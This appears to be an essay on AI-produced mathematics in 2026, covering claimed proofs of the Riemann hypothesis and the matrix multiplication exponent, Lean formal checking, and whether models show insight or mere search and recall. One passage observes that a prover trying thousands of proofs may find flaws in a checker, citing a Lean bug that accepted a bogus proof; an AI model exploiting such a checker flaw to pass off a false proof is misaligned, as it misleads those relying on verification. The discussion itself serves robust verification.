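*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous open problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. Some of these results suit search well. In July, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. A counterexample is a list of polynomials that a computer can check by calculation.

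The two most striking results of November are about infinitely many cases. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that two large n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n³ for the schoolbook method, and that no method can bring the exponent lower. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, had earlier searched for faster methods by playing a game in which each move is one multiplication and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. It found faster methods for particular sizes, but playing the game could never prove that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent, because there are infinitely many methods to rule out.

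Four days earlier Alpöge had released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, and it gives the best possible control over how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the problem, which comes down to limiting how many points a curve can have:

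1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even if a zero where it vanishes m times over counts m times. For instance, (x − 1)³ has degree 3 and one zero, which counts three times.
2. Construct a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere but vanishes m times over at every point of the curve.
3. The curve then has at most d/m points. The larger m is compared with d, the tighter the limit.

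Vanishing m times over means that derivatives vanish too, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace m in the original problem. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of using a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link stands in for some of the missing multiplicity, and the chain's length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes.

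### How much of it was trial and error

In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting. He says Claude "far outpaced" him after that. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

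Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Quanta Magazine's observation that Alpöge spent months on repeated attempts guided by his own expertise, while most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. In the number theory blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) cannot tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but supposes that both played a part.

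An earlier attempt shows more clearly how many ideas failed. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from 41.6 percent. Anthropic calls this an unintended byproduct of the original request. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model wrote 31 million tokens over two sessions. It tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subagents.

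A person might take a whole career to work through 650 failed ideas, but that is a tiny number for a search through strings of symbols. Checking and retrying clearly mattered, but the model's proposals must have excluded nearly all the possibilities before any checking began. Pagel similarly says that nobody can "brute force" such problems, and compares the agents to a research team that splits up a problem, pursues several approaches and drops those that fail. Her comparison is consistent with the search proposal, since Turing's idea of search included the work of whole communities.

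Checking also has to be reliable, because a program that tries thousands of proofs may eventually find a flaw in the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Volunteers therefore ran several checkers on the Riemann proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a shortened version of the proof passed six checkers, four of which use code independent of Lean's.

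### Work on metamathematics itself

One project in logic clearly shows how people and a model divided the work. Saitou and Noguchi proved Gödel's and Solovay's theorems in Lean without AI, then used Claude for later results on provability. One of them chose the strategy, wrote the formal statements and gave directions such as "use induction on the structure of formulas", and Claude wrote the proofs. Such inductions rarely need a special idea, but Lean requires every case, while a textbook can work out a few and leave the rest to the reader.

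The main theorem they finished in this way classifies provability logics. GL describes what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove about its own proofs. One can also take any suitable system T, read □ as "T proves that", and ask which formulas are true whatever sentences replace their letters. The answer depends on which of four descriptions fits T:

- T is sound.
- T is 1-consistent but not sound.
- T is not 1-consistent, but it proves none of the sentences ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on.
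- T proves one of those sentences. The logic then depends on which is the first that it proves.

PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" fits the last description. If PA is consistent, so is this system, yet it proves its own inconsistency. Noguchi estimates that the classification and a reorganization of the existing code took about three weeks of work.

In another experiment, a language model also wrote definitions and statements, about Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with any exponents also in base 2. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. If the first term is 4, or 2², the next is 3³ − 1, or 26. That is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, which becomes 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 2 − 1, or 41. The sequence continues with 60 and 83 and keeps growing for an astronomical number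 of steps. Yet every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches zero, as Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 using infinite ordinals. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove this theorem, which, unlike Gödel's sentence, has no obvious connection with provability.

The model wrote a Lean proof of Kirby and Paris's theorem with no gaps and no extra axioms. Saitou and Noguchi don't count it among their results, because people are still checking the definitions and statements. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the code defines Peano arithmetic correctly. If the model had left most of the induction axioms out of that definition, for example, the theorem would still be true but much less interesting.

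Kirby and Paris's result was already known, but other results in logic are new. They include GPT-6 Astra's argument about a relative of New Foundations, and one from October 2026 that bears on Gödel's letter to von Neumann. According to Pagel, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was about formulas in a simple standard form, built from variables with "and", "or" and "not". If it were true, any program that determines which of these formulas can be true would take, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof means that for any exponential rate, however slow, there is a program whose time grows more slowly. That is still far from the kn or kn² steps that Gödel hoped for, and it doesn't settle P versus NP.

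### Search, insight or recall

A correct proposal could be a lucky guess, a memory or an insight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, suggest a way to measure the difference. They define a model's insightfulness about a problem as the probability that the model names the key technique when given only the problem. A technique may be a construction, an appeal to a known theorem, or a translation of the problem into another framework. In these terms, Cantor's diagonal set is a construction, and Gödel's coding of formulas as numbers is a translation.

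Suppose a proof needs k techniques, and the model finds each with probability at most δ when it is needed. The model's chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is then at most δᵏ. For five techniques, that is 1 in 100,000 if δ = 0.1 and 1 in 32 if δ = 0.5. But if something can confirm each technique before the model goes on, the model would need only about ten attempts per technique even with δ = 0.1, or about fifty in all.

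This suggests that the dispute between search and insight is partly one of degree, because better guesses, more attempts and earlier checks can substitute for one another. The difficulty that Asvin G. raised remains when δ is practically zero, as it might be for a technique that depends on a concept nobody has defined. Early checks are also hard to find, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it will help with the proof.

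Wang and colleagues also tested two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on competition problems. They turned off the models' extended reasoning and asked only for the key ideas. Another model, o3-mini, graded the answers, which were mostly shallow guesses or vague hints. The models usually mentioned one or two easy ideas and missed more central ones. When the researchers trained a model to name the techniques before writing the proof, its proofs improved.

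These models are much weaker than the ones that proved theorems in 2026, and the test was strict. Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning because it lets a model work through a whole proof and then summarize the techniques, which they don't count as insight. But Gödel would arguably have failed this test too, since he discovered the undefinability of truth while trying to prove something else.

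Recall played a large part in the Riemann proof. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But the AI can't have recalled the proof itself, since nobody had written one. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to the suspicion that AI has only solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, which is that people had named this one in advance as a warning sign of very capable AI. Forecasters didn't think it was easy, either. Just before the announcement, those on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035.

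### Proofs that nobody understands yet

De Toffoli and Duede object that the Riemann proof lacks what makes a proof valuable. For most of history, they write, mathematicians had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it, and others could then use those ideas. A proof also gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through it themselves.

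The Lean proof does fairly well on that last point. Anyone with enough computing power can check it without trusting Alpöge or Claude, though they have to trust the checker. The proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Maier wrote two days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Persiflage agrees with De Toffoli and Duede that understanding is the goal, but sees the proof as an opportunity to gain some. Pagel expects the code to contain new links between areas of mathematics, though no one yet knows where they are.

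How quickly people could extract those links depends partly on how far the proof can shrink. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, a mathematician who had been working on a shorter version of his own, tracked its length:

| Version | Date in November | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 17,507,967 |
| Original after volunteers trimmed it | 26 | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition from Anthropic | 25 | 477,927 (about 300,000 by Rubinstein's count) |
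| Compact edition from Anthropic | 25 | about 76,000 by Rubinstein's count |

The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original. Volunteers then made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition, but these removed only 1.5 percent of the definitions and lemmas that the final theorem depends on. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck in a local minimum, where only a bigger step would help. We would expect this if the remaining work requires new concepts. But the large reduction that people at Anthropic made with Claude on 25 November was also such a step.

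People don't necessarily understand a proof because it is shorter. Alpöge's own prose version is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Rubinstein used three AI models to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but didn't prove any of them outright.

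De Toffoli and Duede's complaint would also apply to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem if a machine had proved it in 17 million lines of code. After hearing Gödel in Königsberg, von Neumann needed only ten weeks to get from the first theorem to the second because he could follow Gödel's idea. With only the code, he would have known that arithmetic is incomplete but would have found it much harder to use the result.

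### Models that have read Gödel

Asking current models to prove the incompleteness theorems can't show whether the models would have discovered them. The training data includes the theorems in textbooks, encyclopedias and popular books, so a correct proof may be only recall. Problems that people hadn't solved when a model was trained avoid this difficulty. But the models that solved such problems had already learned the diagonal argument, the coding of formulas and many other methods from people, so their success doesn't show that they would have invented those methods.

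A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before September 1930, when Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem, and ask it whether the axioms of arithmetic settle every arithmetical sentence, a question David Hilbert raised in 1928. The model would have Cantor's diagonal argument, Russell's paradox and *Principia Mathematica* to work with. It would also have Paul Finsler's 1926 argument, which used diagonalization to describe an undecidable sentence but lacked a precise formal system and any coding in arithmetic. Graders would therefore have to check whether the model's answer supplied both.

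Keeping later knowledge out would be hard. A scan with the wrong date, or a modern preface to an old book, could give the answer away. So could the modern examples or judgments from another model that developers usually use, after the main training, to teach a model to answer questions. The experimenters know the answer too, and might hint at it, much as Licato and colleagues gave their program the hint that the liar paradox might help. They could reduce that risk by asking the same question about several theories. For the elementary theory of the real numbers, for instance, the right answer is yes, and Tarski didn't publish his proof until 1948.

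Researchers have begun to train models on old texts, mainly to study history. In December 2025, a team at the University of Zurich released Ranke-4B, a family of models that includes one trained on texts up to 1929. It has four billion parameters and learned from about 80 billion tokens, far fewer than the models behind the proofs of 2026. If a model of that size failed to find Gödel's theorem, the most likely reason would be that it was too weak to do advanced mathematics of any kind.

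A much larger model might not be possible on this plan, because the surviving text from before 1930 is limited and little of it is mathematics. As AlphaZero suggests, a program could instead start from the axioms and rules of arithmetic, generate its own problems, and train on the proofs it finds. It would need no human text, so later discoveries could not leak in through its training data. But the rules of AlphaZero's games defined winning, and AlphaProof's problems came from people. Researchers would have to work out how to reward this program for a promising definition before the program had used that definition to prove anything.
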